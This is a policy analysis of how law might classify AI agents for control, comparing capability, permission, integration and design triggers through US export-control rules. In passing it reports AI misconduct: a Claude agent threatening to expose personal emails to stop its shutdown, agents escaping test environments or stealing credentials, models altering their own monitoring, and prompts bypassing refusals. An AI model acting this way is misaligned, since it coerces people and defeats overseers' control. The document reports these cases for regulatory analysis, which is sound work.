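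Their opening example is a vending machine in Anthropic's office, run by the company's model Claude. At first the agent lost money, partly by selling novelty metal cubes below cost. Months later, Anthropic repeated the experiment with better models and a second agent as "CEO", and results in the company's offices improved substantially. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Because the system was the same in both places, neither testing the model nor auditing its permissions would have predicted the difference. This is good evidence for considering deployment context, but weaker evidence for a trigger based on permissions alone.

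Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should consider the settings in which agents work and the law that already governs those settings, such as contract, tort and financial regulation. Applied fully, this approach would make a special class of controlled agents unnecessary. For example, a grid regulator already decides who may operate a grid and on what conditions, and it could apply those conditions to an agent.

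Models deployed internally, meaning only within the developer's own organisation, may have the widest access of all. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) sort the access that such a system might have into reading resources and information, creating new resources, and using digital or physical ones. A model that helps to build its successor could need a lot of computing power, access to the company's code and permission to add its own code without review. In principle, it could be allowed to change its own weights or the software that monitors it. It might also lack the training that makes public models refuse harmful requests.

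They found no public evidence of what access developers actually give such systems, so this describes a possibility. They also show that the period before release can be long. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. A law that applies only when a product goes on sale would miss that period. A rule based on permissions would cover it, but so would a capability rule that applied before internal use, such as the one in the draft SAFE AI Act. Internal deployment is therefore a reason not to use release as the trigger, but it does not settle the choice between capability and permissions.

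### The four deployments ranked

The four deployments rank equally on capability but differ in permissions and integration. Their order depends on how one measures permissions. In the table, the targeting agent in (d) only ranks targets for an officer to approve, and the control-room staff in (c) have come to rely on their agent.

| Deployment | Capability | Breadth of permissions | Worst direct result of a permitted action | Integration |
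|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Chat assistant | Equal | Narrowest | None | None |
| (b) Coding agent on an isolated machine | Equal | Widest | A ruined test machine | None |
| (c) Utility agent with write access | Equal | Second widest | A blackout | Deep |
| (d) Targeting agent, advice only | Equal | Third widest | None | Deep |

Counting permissions ranks the harmless coding agent highest. Ranking by direct harm puts the utility first but places the targeting agent level with the homework assistant, and only integration distinguishes those two. A workable rule must therefore consider both permissions and integration, and it must judge permissions by what they control rather than by their number.

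Which of (c) and (d) ranks higher depends largely on how long the officer has to review a recommendation. An officer with ten minutes and independent intelligence can catch a bad one, but an officer with ten seconds will usually follow it, so the agent effectively chooses the targets.

### A sample rule

A rule along these lines might read:

> 1. A deployer must obtain a licence before operating a controlled agent.
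> 2. A general-purpose AI agent is a controlled agent if:
>    - (i) its deployer has authorised it to change the settings or operation of a critical system without a person approving each change; or
>    - (ii) the people who operate a critical system normally follow the agent's output without making their own assessment.
> 3. A critical system is a weapon system, or any system whose failure would probably kill people or cut off electricity or water to more than 10,000 homes.

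The rule specifies actions rather than tools because one tool can permit different kinds of action. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* notes that a single connector to the code-hosting site GitHub lets an agent both read proposed changes and commit new code. A list of controlled connectors would therefore treat an agent that only reads code the same as one that also changes it.

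The rule works fairly well on the four deployments. It leaves (a) and (b) uncontrolled, controls (c) under the first test, and controls (d) under the second if officers usually accept the ranking.

It also covers agents that hardly need a licence. An agent that is only allowed to change the colours on the control-room screens is changing a critical system's settings. So is one that adjusts a water pump within limits enforced by a separate mechanical device. The second test would cover a weather-forecasting agent if grid operators plan around its forecasts, as they probably would. Drafters could exempt changes that cannot affect safety, but somebody would then have to decide, for each system, which changes qualify. People would also disagree about which systems are critical. According to Stix and colleagues, official lists already differ, with the EU's including space and the American one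 including dams.

The omissions are worse, and they include agents that can only read and write messages. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude access to a simulated company's emails and a broad goal. The agent learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, and it threatened to reveal personal information it had found there unless they cancelled the plan. It only needed to read and write messages, which any office assistant can do.

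The rule can also miss an agent whose work a person approves but cannot fully check. Suppose that an agent writes the software for the utility's equipment, and an engineer approves 200 of its changes a day. Nobody could examine them all, but the first test does not apply because a person has approved each one. A deployer could also divide the work among several agents, each with too little authority or influence to meet either test. The rule would miss the developer's internal research agent too, because an AI laboratory is not a critical system. Adding AI research to the definition, as Stix and colleagues' list suggests, would cover every coding assistant that a laboratory uses.

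The hardest gap to close is in the word "authorised". The first test does not cover an agent that steals a password or escapes from a test environment, because nobody authorised that access. Replacing "has authorised it to change" with "it is able to change" would close the gap, but it would also turn the permissions rule into a capability rule. Sharkey and colleagues call what an agent could reach by its own efforts its reachable capability, and the only way to estimate that is to test how good the agent is at breaking in.

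### Misuse that needs no permissions

The sample rule also does not cover a chat assistant that talks a novice through making a nerve agent, because no critical system depends on the assistant. This is the main objection to classifying by permissions, and the literature in favour of the approach mostly leaves it unanswered. Stix and colleagues leave the details of misuse outside the scope of their guide. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that some risks are easier to handle in the model. They give prohibited content as an example, because preventing it in the model is more reliable than having every company that builds an agent add its own safeguards.

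Sharkey and colleagues have a partial answer. They count the number of people who can use a system among its affordances, so publishing the weights of a model that can explain how to build a bioweapon is a huge increase in access, and they would require an audit first. But wide access is a reason for control only after somebody has established that the model has a dangerous capability. A recipe assistant with a hundred million users is just as widely accessible and poses no such danger.

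Malicious users are a further difficulty. Someone who downloads a model's weights to attack a power station will give the agent every permission it can use and will not apply for a licence. Osogami admits that his limit would not stop such people, although the state could still punish them afterwards. Permission rules work on utilities, banks and armies, which have something to lose and keep records. Only a rule that applies before a model's weights are published is much help against an anonymous attacker.

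Supporters can reply that permissions should be a second trigger alongside capability. Sharkey and colleagues' framework supports this. They treat capability and affordances as separate dimensions, with more auditing as either increases.

What the law covers then depends largely on whether it joins the triggers with "and" or "or". If control requires both a dangerous model and dangerous access, the law misses the nerve-agent assistant, which has no access, and a weak model that runs a grid badly, which has no dangerous skills. If either trigger is enough, the law covers both systems. A dangerous model would then stay controlled even when used in the homework assistant, but this is tolerable if the two triggers carry different duties. The developer would have the model tested once, before release or internal use. The utility would need a licence for its agent, and the school that runs the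 homework assistant would have no duties.

The two triggers are still not fully independent. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable system might persuade researchers to give it internet access, even if it could only talk to them through a single terminal. Stix and colleagues expect that future systems may find ways around the limits in their guide. A list of permissions is therefore good evidence of what a weak agent can reach, but less reliable for a strong one. Regulators would have to stop relying on it at some level of capability, and nobody has worked out what that level is.

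## The case for classifying by design: the export-control test for generic components

The purpose a product is designed for is more stable than an agent's permissions and easier to establish than a model's dangerous skills. Engineers settle it before the first sale and usually leave evidence of it in specifications, contracts and marketing plans. Supporters of classifying by design want the law to rely on that evidence. A model that a contractor trained to find missile launchers would be controlled from the start, while a model built for office work would remain uncontrolled even if an army bought a copy.

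American export control already classifies ordinary parts by design in its catch-all entries for "specially designed" parts and software. Both the ITAR and the EAR define the phrase at length, and a manufacturer can apply either definition before it knows who its customers will be. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2013), which introduced the ITAR's definition, confirmed that manufacturers need not monitor sales after a product's release, and that a first sale to armed forces, or even predominant use by them, does not make a product specially designed.

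Officials had another reason to prefer design to capability. A draft control on military engines covered those "capable of" certain performance. Four commenters objected that this phrase did not describe the actual article, and the Department of State replaced it with "specially designed". Engines and language models may both be capable of many things that nobody built them to do.

### Catch and release

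The EAR's definition of "specially designed", in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, has two halves, which officials call the "catch" and the "release". The catch gives two broad descriptions of what qualifies, and the release lists exclusions for parts and software. The ITAR's version, in eCFR's *§ 120.41 Specially designed*, has the same structure.

The narrower catch covers an item whose development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving or exceeding the performance levels, characteristics or functions in a control-list entry. BIS illustrates this with a garage door opener and a CCL entry for equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. The opener sends an encoded signal that makes another device act, so somebody could connect it to a bomb. But its range is short and its encoding is simple, so its development has not given it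 the properties that would meet the test. A device with a longer range, better encoding and signals specific to blasting caps would be caught.

The broader catch covers any part, component, accessory, attachment or software "for use in or with" a listed item, even if it has no special properties. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2013) adopted the definition, it rejected requests to apply the "peculiarly responsible" standard to parts as well. A simple part may be essential for keeping a sophisticated weapon working, and BIS thought exporters would disagree about which parts met the standard. It wanted a definition that ten people with the same facts would apply the same way.

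By itself, the broader catch would cover every screw in a fighter aircraft. The releases narrow it, and a part or program needs to meet only one of them to be excluded.

| Release | ITAR | EAR | Needs records from development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official determination | The State Department has ruled that the item falls under the EAR | The government has classified the item as EAR99 or under an entry that does not use "specially designed" | No |
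| Fasteners | Screws, bolts, washers, springs, wire, solder and similar named parts | The same | No |
| Production | The item matches one used in a commodity that is or was in production and that the USML does not enumerate | The item matches one used in a product that is or was in production and is either unlisted or under anti-terrorism controls only | No |
| Mixed use | Developers knew it was for both USML articles and commodities outside the USML | Developers knew it was for listed items and also for unlisted ones or ones under anti-terrorism controls only | Yes |
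| General purpose | Developers did not know of any particular commodity or type of commodity it was for | The same | Yes |
| Low-control use | No such release | Developers knew it was for EAR99 items, alone or together with items under anti-terrorism controls only | Yes |

For the production release, two parts match if they have the same function, performance, form and fit. The form may differ if the maker changed it solely to make the part fit. Anti-terrorism controls are the lightest on the CCL and cover many ordinary civil aircraft.

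For the last three releases, the exporter must have documents from the time of development. Both regulations give the same examples: concept design information, marketing plans, declarations in patent applications and contracts. Without such documents, the exporter cannot use these releases, even if its account of the product's origin is true. A designer also cannot claim ignorance by deliberately not asking what a customer is building, because the ITAR's definition of "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, which officials may infer from wilful avoidance of the facts.

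The two regulations give different results for military items on the Commerce list, which are mostly in a group of entries called the 600 series. Suppose engineers design a part for both a fighter on the USML and a military transport plane in the 600 series. The ITAR's mixed-use release applies because the transport plane is not on the USML, but the EAR's does not, because the plane is listed and controlled for more than anti-terrorism reasons. The part leaves the State Department's control but stays under Commerce's. An exporter may therefore have to apply the test separately for the USML, the 600 series and the rest of the CCL, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014).

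The releases do not apply to finished products, or "end items", such as aircraft and computers. For these, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats the "peculiarly responsible" question as the entire definition.

### Why the 2013 reform replaced the older wording

Before the reform, the Munitions List's aircraft category covered all generic parts "specifically designed or modified" for a defense article, however little they mattered to American military advantage. BIS's definition of encryption items still uses the older style, leaving to the State Department any that are "specifically designed, developed, configured, adapted or modified for military applications". Read literally, such wording covers a bracket reshaped for a tank as well as the tank's gun sight.

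The EAR used "specially designed" without defining it, except for missile technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found that companies in similar industries read the phrase in incompatible ways, although some commenters thought it had a natural meaning that everybody understood. Some companies applied the missile definition to all their products, and others extended a government ruling on one product to similar ones. Some believed that a part was free of control if it performed like a civilian part, while others treated any small change in shape as decisive. Competitors with similar products therefore faced different rules. Stephanie Hart, a company's export compliance director, recalled in a comment that BIS had pointed exporters to a court decision for the meaning.

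Two commenters cited minutes from a 1975 meeting of COCOM, the Western export-control body of the Cold War, to argue that a part is specially designed only if it has no other use. BIS rejected this reading as inadequate for national security. Under that reading, a missile part would have escaped control as soon as somebody found a civilian use for it.

The reform's larger aim was to name controlled parts individually and rely less on catch-all entries. For aircraft, the Department of State replaced the general control with a list of specific parts, plus a catch-all for parts specially designed for certain stealthy aircraft such as the B-2 and the F-35. BIS also asked whether it could name every specially designed component on its own list. It received four replies, two of which stressed how difficult this would be, so it kept the phrase "specially designed" and defined it.

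The new definition kept intent in the law. One commenter complained that it still focused on what designers meant to do instead of on the features that make an item militarily useful. The Department of State said it had tried to minimize its use of intent but acknowledged that it had not eliminated it. The mixed-use and general-purpose releases both depend on what developers knew.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also wrote that if an item is so significant that it needs control whatever its designer intended, the government has an obligation to put it on a list. The design test was therefore never meant for general-purpose products that are dangerous in themselves. Listing model weights by training compute, as the AI Diffusion Rule did, is the kind of remedy BIS had in mind for them.

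### A fuel pump, step by step

BIS uses an aircraft fuel pump to explain the production release, and the same example can illustrate the whole test. Suppose an American company makes the pump for a civil aircraft under anti-terrorism controls only, then adapts it for a military transport plane.

1. **The Munitions List.** The company starts here, and a specific entry takes priority over a catch-all, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) explains. Suppose that no entry names the pump and that the transport plane is not one of the stealthy aircraft. The ITAR then does not apply.
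2. **The 600 series.** One entry covers unnamed parts specially designed for military aircraft, so the company turns to the EAR's definition.
3. **The catch.** The pump is for use in a military aircraft. The broader catch covers it, and the company can skip the "peculiarly responsible" question.
4. **Official determination.** Nobody has ruled on this pump. The company may request a ruling, but the Commerce, State and Defense Departments must all agree that the pump does not deserve control.
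5. **Fasteners.** A pump is not among the named parts.
6. **Production.** If the company only reshaped the pump to fit the transport plane, it still matches the civil pump, and this release applies. If the company also used stronger materials so that it could pump at higher pressure, the performance differs and the release does not apply.
7. **Mixed use.** The high-pressure pump can still escape control if documents from its development show that the engineers meant it for civil aircraft too. A memo written years later will not do.
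8. **General purpose.** The engineers knew that the pump was for aircraft, which are a type of commodity, so this release fails.
9. **Low-control use.** A military transport plane is not a low-control item, so this fails as well.

A high-pressure pump that the company developed only for the transport plane is therefore specially designed, and its export falls under the 600 series rules.

The high-pressure pump's status can still change if an aircraft maker later installs it in a civil aircraft and puts that aircraft into production. The production release then applies regardless of the pump's history. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that such a part has crossed over into wider commercial use. Later military sales do not bring a released civil pump under control. The test therefore considers a part's commercial history as well as its design, but only to loosen control.

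### Algorithms, training data and models

Applying these ideas to AI first requires deciding whether a model is software or technology. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, wrote in 2026 that algorithms, training data and models may fall into either category. The lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which member states coordinate export controls, set a different test for each. Unlisted software is controlled if it is "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology, meaning information such as blueprints, formulae and technical models, is controlled if it is "required" for a listed item's controlled performance.

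BIS explains "required" with an imaginary product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Three production techniques can get it only to 399 MHz, and adding two more gets it to 400 or above. Only those two are "required" in the legal sense, because they are peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level, even though a manufacturer needs all five to make the product.

SIPRI's account applies the same logic to each stage of building a model. Basic machine-learning algorithms have so many applications that they would mostly fail the "required" test, even if the finished model that uses them is controlled. Raw data enables little by itself, but once developers select, label and augment it for a particular job, the dataset is better evidence of what they want the model to do. For example, 50,000 labelled images of missile launchers indicate a model's purpose far more clearly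 than a training set of ordinary street scenes. The trained model's characteristics can then show how far it enables a listed item to perform its function.

Many arms producers collect and label their own data or commission a private dataset, which makes it easier for the authorities to tell whether a model is specially designed. The approach is weaker for off-the-shelf models intended for many uses, which can still end up in sensitive military systems. SIPRI does not think that export controls can cover every transfer of such models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. Software that is in the public domain or sold at retail without restrictions is also generally exempt.

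States interpret the shared wording of the tests differently, so some apply them more strictly than others. The American definition is a national choice, which BIS defended as consistent with the country's international commitments. States also have not agreed on which military uses of AI are dangerous enough to justify a strict reading. SIPRI suggests that they publish guidance on "specially designed or modified" and "required", and say which end uses should trigger control, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons. New list entries for particular technologies, such as facial recognition, would reduce the need for interpretation.

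The word "modified" is especially open to disagreement. For missile technology, BIS defines "designed or modified" to include equipment that development or modification has made fit for a particular application, even if it also has other uses. Its example is a titanium-coated pump that was designed for a missile but can also handle corrosive fluids in a factory. A state that read "modified" this way for AI could control a general-purpose model after a small amount of military fine-tuning, even if the model still had other uses.

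### Analysis: the utility agent

Neither American definition mentions AI agents, so applying them to deployments (c) and (d) is a matter of inference, not of official rulings.

The catch probably does not cover the utility agent in (c), because ordinary civilian grid equipment is unlikely to be on either list, except perhaps under anti-terrorism controls. Software for unlisted equipment is not software for use with a listed item. If the equipment is under anti-terrorism controls only, the broader catch applies, but a developer with the right documents can use the low-control release. A nuclear plant might be different, because the CCL has a category for nuclear facilities and equipment.

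The test depends on a product's connection to items that governments have already listed, and those lists cover weapons and sensitive technology, not accidents at home. It therefore does not cover an agent that can black out a city, even though it covers a high-pressure fuel pump.

A legislature could respond by listing grid control systems. The broader catch would then cover the utility's agent, but the releases would exempt most of its components, because the same model works in the chat assistant and the utility may have used a standard harness. Only the software written specifically for the grid would remain controlled. The agent's write access would make no difference, because changing a credential from read-only to write does not change anything the engineers designed.

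### Analysis: the targeting agent

If the Munitions List names the targeting system in deployment (d) and a contractor builds an agent for it, the first problem is whether the agent is a component or a finished item. BIS defines an end item as a system, equipment or assembled commodity that is ready for its intended use. If the contractor ships computers, screens and sensors with the agent installed, the whole product is an end item and gets no releases. If the contractor sends the agent as a download, it is software and is eligible for all the releases, even though it does the same work.

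This loophole matters little for the first delivery, because the complete targeting system is on the list by name. It matters more for updates, because a new model that the contractor sends for the same system six months later is a separate piece of software with its own classification.

Model weights may not legally be software. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions, whereas weights are numbers that a program uses. The AI Diffusion Rule listed weights as technology. If they are technology, the relevant test under the EAR would be "required", and the "specially designed" releases would not apply. But required technology may be shared by different products, so a chat assistant's use of the same general-purpose weights would not by itself exempt them. The exporter would have to argue that the weights were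 not peculiarly responsible for the system's controlled performance.

If the weights do count as software, it is still difficult to decide which later changes are "development". BIS defines development as all stages before serial production, including prototype testing, "configuration design" and "integration design".

Fine-tuning is the easiest case. A new version that changes a product's basic performance or capability goes back into development until it enters production. Training a general model on labelled images of missile launchers is surely such a change. Fine-tuning that only shortens the model's reports looks more like a "feature enhancement", which leaves the product in production. Both use the same technique, so whether the product goes back into development must depend on how the fine-tuning changes the model.

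A system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task, is harder to classify because the same text could count as development or as use, depending on who writes it and when. A contractor that writes and tests a prompt for ranking targets is doing something close to configuration design. An officer who types the same words after delivery is using the product, and BIS does not let later use change an item's status.

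Tool connections have the same problem. Designing a link between the agent and a radar feed resembles integration design, but installing the link may be part of production, because BIS's definition of "production" includes integration. Switching on an existing connector in a settings menu is probably neither integration design nor production.

These distinctions matter mainly for the releases, because the broader catch applies to any software for use with a weapon, even if no one developed it for that purpose. If the contractor classifies each piece of the agent separately, the likely results are as follows.

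| Piece of the targeting agent | Release most likely to apply | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose weights, unchanged | Production or mixed use | Released |
| Weights fine-tuned on military images | None, unless a civilian product uses a matching model | Specially designed |
| Standard harness | Production or mixed use | Released |
| Harness written for the targeting system | None | Specially designed |
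| System prompt for ranking targets | None | Specially designed if the prompt counts as software |
| Credential for the sensor feed | Not applicable | Outside the design test |

The contractor could also classify the bundle as one piece of software. No civilian product does the same thing, so the bundle would be specially designed and the general-purpose weights would be controlled as part of it. The definitions do not settle which approach is right. Separate export rules govern an ordinary part after somebody builds it into a weapon.

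### How much general-purpose origin excuses

General-purpose origin releases nearly every unmodified model already in commercial use. The production release is the simplest route because it needs no development records. The same weights already work in civilian products, so they match in every respect. One technicality is that the ITAR requires the matching software to work in or with a "commodity". If that word excludes software, as it does in the EAR, the developer may have to point to a physical product that runs the model, such as a laptop, and not just to a chat service.

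A model supplied to an army before it is available to civilians is harder to release from control, because it has no civilian counterpart yet, so the developer must rely on its records. The general-purpose release requires that the developer did not know of any particular commodity or type of commodity the model would be used in or with. A laboratory that signed a contract for a targeting system during training would lose this release, but it could still use the mixed-use one if its plans also covered civilian products. General awareness that armies might buy the model would probably not disqualify the laboratory. The Department of State chose the "knowledge" standard partly for developers who can see a market for a function but cannot tell whether buyers will use it for civilian or military purposes.

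The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) guidance is inconsistent. When BIS adopted the definition, it stated that a part cannot be general-purpose if its developer knows that it is for an aircraft. Yet its later FAQs point to the same release for a part developed for machine tools, medical equipment and aircraft. On the stricter reading, a laboratory's product cannot be general-purpose if its marketing plan names hospital equipment and military vehicles. The looser reading treats a product as general-purpose if the list of uses is long enough. This suits AI models better, but it gives developers a reason to add civilian uses to their paperwork. The requirement that the documents establish the facts "in their totality" offers some protection against this.

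Agents are less uniform than models. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2013) told BIS that an application-specific chip would most likely be specially designed, but that the status of other semiconductors was less clear. A contractor's fine-tuned model with a custom harness is like the application-specific chip, and a standard model in a standard harness is like a multipurpose chip. The design test works well on agents like the contractor's. It also covers the small military image detectors that compute thresholds miss, if they are for use with a listed weapon.

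Even for a custom agent, much depends on how one describes its function, which BIS defines for software as the actions it performs. An agent that "ranks targets for attack" has no civilian equivalent, but the same agent described as one that "finds vehicles in aerial images and ranks them by a score" might match a traffic-monitoring program. If the two programs also had the same performance, the production release could free the military version. The fuel pump raises this problem less, because engineers can measure pressure and flow and have less room to argue about what a pump does.

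The design test's most serious weakness is that better models need less special development. A contractor with a weak model must collect military data, fine-tune the model and write a custom harness, and this work leaves evidence of a military purpose. With a strong enough model, the contractor may need only a standard harness, a page of instructions and a connection to the sensors. The test would control a crude purpose-built detector but release most of a much more capable agent that does the same job.

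Removing the releases for weapons software would close this gap, but the broader catch would then also cover the targeting system's operating system, database and mapping software. Like the language model, these are general-purpose products for use in a weapon, so a test of design cannot single out the model as the component that matters.

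## Export rules that turn on incorporation, attachment and activation

The "specially designed" test depends on how engineers developed a part, while other export rules depend on what someone later does with it, such as building it into a larger product, attaching it to a weapon or switching on a dormant function. These rules are the closest export law comes to triggers based on integration and permissions. Regulators wrote them for other products, so the agent rules suggested here are inferences from their wording.

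### A military part inside a civilian product

The ITAR continues to control a defense article after it is built into an unlisted product. Exporters call this provision, which appears in Lexaris' *Part 120—Purpose and Definitions*, the "see-through rule" because officials look through the product to the defense article inside. The State Department wrote in October 2020 guidance that a component in a larger system does "not lose its identity", according to Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Issues ITAR Guidance on 'See-Through Rule'* (2020). The rule also covers software, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *DDTC Publishes New FAQs on Defense Services Performed by U.S. Persons Abroad*. *Navigating the ITAR See-Through Rule*, by the training firm Learn Export Compliance, says the rule exists partly because a buyer could take the finished product apart to get at the military technology.

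Suppose a Norwegian company makes a $20,000 drone for mountain rescue and installs an American image-recognition module that is on the Munitions List. Under the rule, only the module remains controlled, but the company cannot deliver the drone without it, so every foreign sale needs the State Department's approval, whatever the module's price. A small sensor called the QRS-11 caused the same problem for civil airliners.

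Building a civilian part into a weapon does not make the part military, either. A State Department licence can cover Commerce-controlled items exported with a defense article, but Lexaris shows that those items remain under Commerce's control for any later transaction. The general-purpose weights in deployment (d), the targeting system, could therefore be exported under that system's licence without becoming a defense article.

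The equivalent rule for agents would keep a controlled model under control in every agent that contains it. Integrating a model into an agent would then neither loosen controls nor trigger them. The homework assistant would be under the same control as the targeting agent if both used a controlled model.

The rule would work while the weights remained a distinct file that someone could copy out of the product. It would be harder to apply after a developer averaged the weights with another model's, and harder still after a developer trained a new model on the old one's outputs (distillation). The new model may contain none of the old one's weights, in which case officials would have no original part to find.

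### What a percentage could measure

The EAR are more lenient towards foreign products with American parts. Under the *de minimis* rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, such a product generally stays outside American jurisdiction if controlled American content makes up no more than 25 per cent of its value. For a few countries, including Cuba, the limit is 10 per cent. The calculation is:

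American share = (value of controlled American content ÷ value of the foreign product) × 100

The Bureau of Industry and Security tells companies to use fair market prices and to count only content that would need a licence for the product's destination. Suppose the Norwegian company replaces the military module with a $3,000 American navigation unit from the Commerce list, and the unit would need a licence for both Brazil and Cuba. The American share is 3,000 ÷ 20,000, or 15 per cent. The drone is therefore subject to the EAR if it goes to Cuba but not if it goes to Brazil.

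For some sensitive content, BIS sets the limit at zero, so the presence of a part is enough to bring a product under the EAR, whatever the part's share of the price. If the navigation unit belonged to the 600 series of military items and the drone were going to China, even a $20 unit would be enough. The zero limit also applies to foreign-made military goods that contain certain listed items and are going to China or another country in the same group.

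Percentages are harder to interpret for software because they depend on a sales forecast. BIS values a foreign program by adding the orders received when it incorporates the American content to an estimate of all future sales. Suppose a developer pays a one-off fee of $300,000 for a controlled American component, has orders worth $1 million and expects another $4 million in sales. The American share is 6 per cent, but it would be 30 per cent without the forecast. The same program could therefore be inside or outside the EAR depending on how well its developer expects it to sell. The developer must be able to support the forecast with documents, but honest forecasts can differ widely.

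Price is an even worse measure for AI models. Many developers give their weights away, so the most important component of an agent may cost nothing. A hosted model, which runs on its provider's servers, may not count at all, because BIS treats American content as incorporated only if it is essential to the product, customarily sold with it and exported with it. A foreign agent can send every request to a hosted American model, and depend on it completely, without the weights ever leaving those servers.

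The other obvious measures a legislature could choose also fail. The share of parameters would understate the effect of small additions, because extra weights equal to 1 per cent of a model's size can turn it into a specialist missile spotter. The share of decisions would be more relevant to integration, but an agent that makes only 2 per cent of a utility's switching decisions may make the one that causes a blackout. The zero limit is the part of the *de minimis* rule that transfers best, and it works like the see-through rule.

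### When a part takes the status of its host

Some entries on the Commerce list come closer to an integration trigger because they change a part's status when it becomes part of a larger system. Under a note in eCFR's version of the list, an ordinary digital computer takes the control status of the equipment that contains it if the computer is essential to that equipment but is not a "principal element". Similarly, eCFR's *The United States Munitions List* places a large gun integrated into a ship or aircraft in the category for its carrier, while a stand-alone gun stays in the category for guns.

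Encryption rules sometimes work in the opposite direction, with a component determining the status of the product that contains it. A product whose main purpose is unrelated to encryption can still fall under the encryption entry if it contains a component that the entry would control on its own. The eCFR gives the example of an exercise bike with a built-in web browser. The bike stays outside the entry because its only relevant encryption is in the browser, which qualifies for a mass-market exclusion.

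The embedded-computer note suits the integration view better. If a model took the status of the system around it, the homework assistant would remain free of export controls, while an agent in a listed grid-control system would be subject to them. However, it is hard to decide which product counts as the model's host. The model is a small part of the grid-control system but plainly the principal element of the agent. A contractor could avoid the rule by arguing that the agent, not the grid-control system, is the host.

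### Integrated or only attached

Category I(c) of the Munitions List covers firearms "specially designed to integrate fire control, automatic tracking, or automatic firing", with precision-guided firearms as the example. The full note beneath it reads: "Integration does not include only attaching to the firearm or rail." A rail is the standard mounting strip for sights and torches.

A hunting rifle might have an electronic scope clipped to its rail. The scope measures the distance and displays an aiming point, but the hunter decides when to fire and pulls an ordinary trigger. Under the note, mounting the scope is not integration. A manufacturer might instead build a rifle with an electronic link between scope and trigger. The hunter marks a target and holds the trigger down, and the rifle fires only when the barrel lines up. This is surely integration, because the scope's output controls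 when the weapon fires.

The note excludes mere attachment but does not define what more is required. A wire that sends the scope's reading to a separate screen goes beyond mounting but does not affect the firing mechanism. The entry also refers to design, so a rifle built with a trigger connection for a fire-control computer might qualify before the computer is installed.

Some clip-on devices are controlled, because another entry in the eCFR's list covers attachments specially designed for automatic targeting. If an owner clips such a device to an ordinary hunting rifle, the attachment is controlled but Category I(c) does not cover the rifle.

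Older *de minimis* guidance used a similar distinction. A superseded note in Chan Robles' *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 2 to Part 734* treated American accessories as separate items if they were merely rack-mounted or connected by cable, even if they were intended for use with foreign equipment. The current rules are looser for software. They count a program as "bundled" with a machine if it is configured for that machine and shipped with it, even if the two are not physically integrated.

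A connection is too weak a test for agents because nearly every agent has one. A better test would treat an agent as integrated into a system when its output starts, stops, aims or adjusts one of the system's functions without a separate human command. A utility agent that only reads sensors would then be like the scope on the rail. If an administrator gave it write access, it would be like the scope that controls the trigger. The test would also exempt the weather-forecasting agent that the earlier sample rule covered, as long as people still make the switching decisions.

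This version treats an advisory targeting agent as an attachment, even if officers approve its suggestions in two seconds. The Munitions List remedies this with a separate entry for targeting attachments, which does not depend on integration. A legislature could likewise list advisory targeting agents by name. But it would have to anticipate each dangerous kind of advice, and a standard agent given a page of instructions would probably not count as specially designed for any of them.

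### A dormant function and its key

Encryption entry 5A002 is the closest precedent for controlling a grant of access. It covers several classes of equipment designed or modified to use strong encryption for confidentiality, such as a symmetric cipher with a key longer than 56 bits. But under the eCFR text, the entry applies only if the encryption is usable, has already been activated, or can be activated "by any means other than secure 'cryptographic activation'".

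The Bureau of Industry and Security defines cryptographic activation as a technique that specifically enables an item's encryption through a mechanism built by its manufacturer. The mechanism must be tied to one copy of the item or to one customer. The Bureau's examples are digitally signed certificates and licence keys based on serial numbers. The Bureau explains that the test used to be an exclusion in a note, and that moving it into the main text did not change what it released from control.

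A manufacturer might ship a network router with strong encryption switched off, so that only a key made for that router's serial number can switch it on. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cryptographic Activation* explains that this router falls under 5A002.a only once somebody uses the key. If the mechanism is insecure, the router is controlled from the start. The same would be true if a single password unlocked every router the company had sold, because the password would not be tied to one router or one customer.

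The key has its own entry, 5A002.b, which covers a "cryptographic activation token". This is an item designed or modified to turn an uncontrolled product into a controlled one, or to add controlled encryption to a product already on the list. Matching entries cover tokens in the form of software or technology. The manufacturer could therefore face fewer restrictions on exporting the dormant router than on exporting the key that activates it.

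An agent rule on this model might read:

> 1. An agent is controlled if its ability to operate a critical system is usable, or if anyone can enable that ability without a secure activation tied to one installation or one customer.
> 2. A credential, file or program designed to enable that ability is also controlled.

Suppose the provider of the utility agent in deployment (c) delivers it in read-only form. If write access requires a signed certificate issued for that power station, the agent is uncontrolled on delivery, the certificate is controlled, and the agent becomes controlled when the utility installs the certificate. If a technician can instead allow write access by editing a settings file, the agent is controlled from the day it ships. Ordinary harnesses let the deployer change such settings, so most would need a stronger lock for a read-only agent to be uncontrolled on delivery.

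This would partly close a gap in the earlier sample rule, which did not cover an agent that gained unauthorised access. If the agent can get around its own lock, the lock is not secure, and the agent is controlled even if it has never done so. The agent's capability would still matter, but only for judging whether the lock is secure.

Developers could not rely on training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Users have often bypassed such refusals with prompts, and anyone who holds the weights can weaken them with further training. A dangerous capability is therefore usable by the standard of 5A002 even if the model has been trained to refuse requests for it.

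The encryption entry has two advantages that an agent rule would lack. One is that encryption is a distinct function with a measurable strength, and engineers can build a way to switch it off. An agent's ability to operate a grid comes from general skill combined with access, so there may be no single function to switch off. The other is that the router's maker builds the activation mechanism, whereas a utility usually issues the credentials for its own control system. The second clause would therefore have to cover the utility's administrators, who create credentials every day, as well as the agent's provider.

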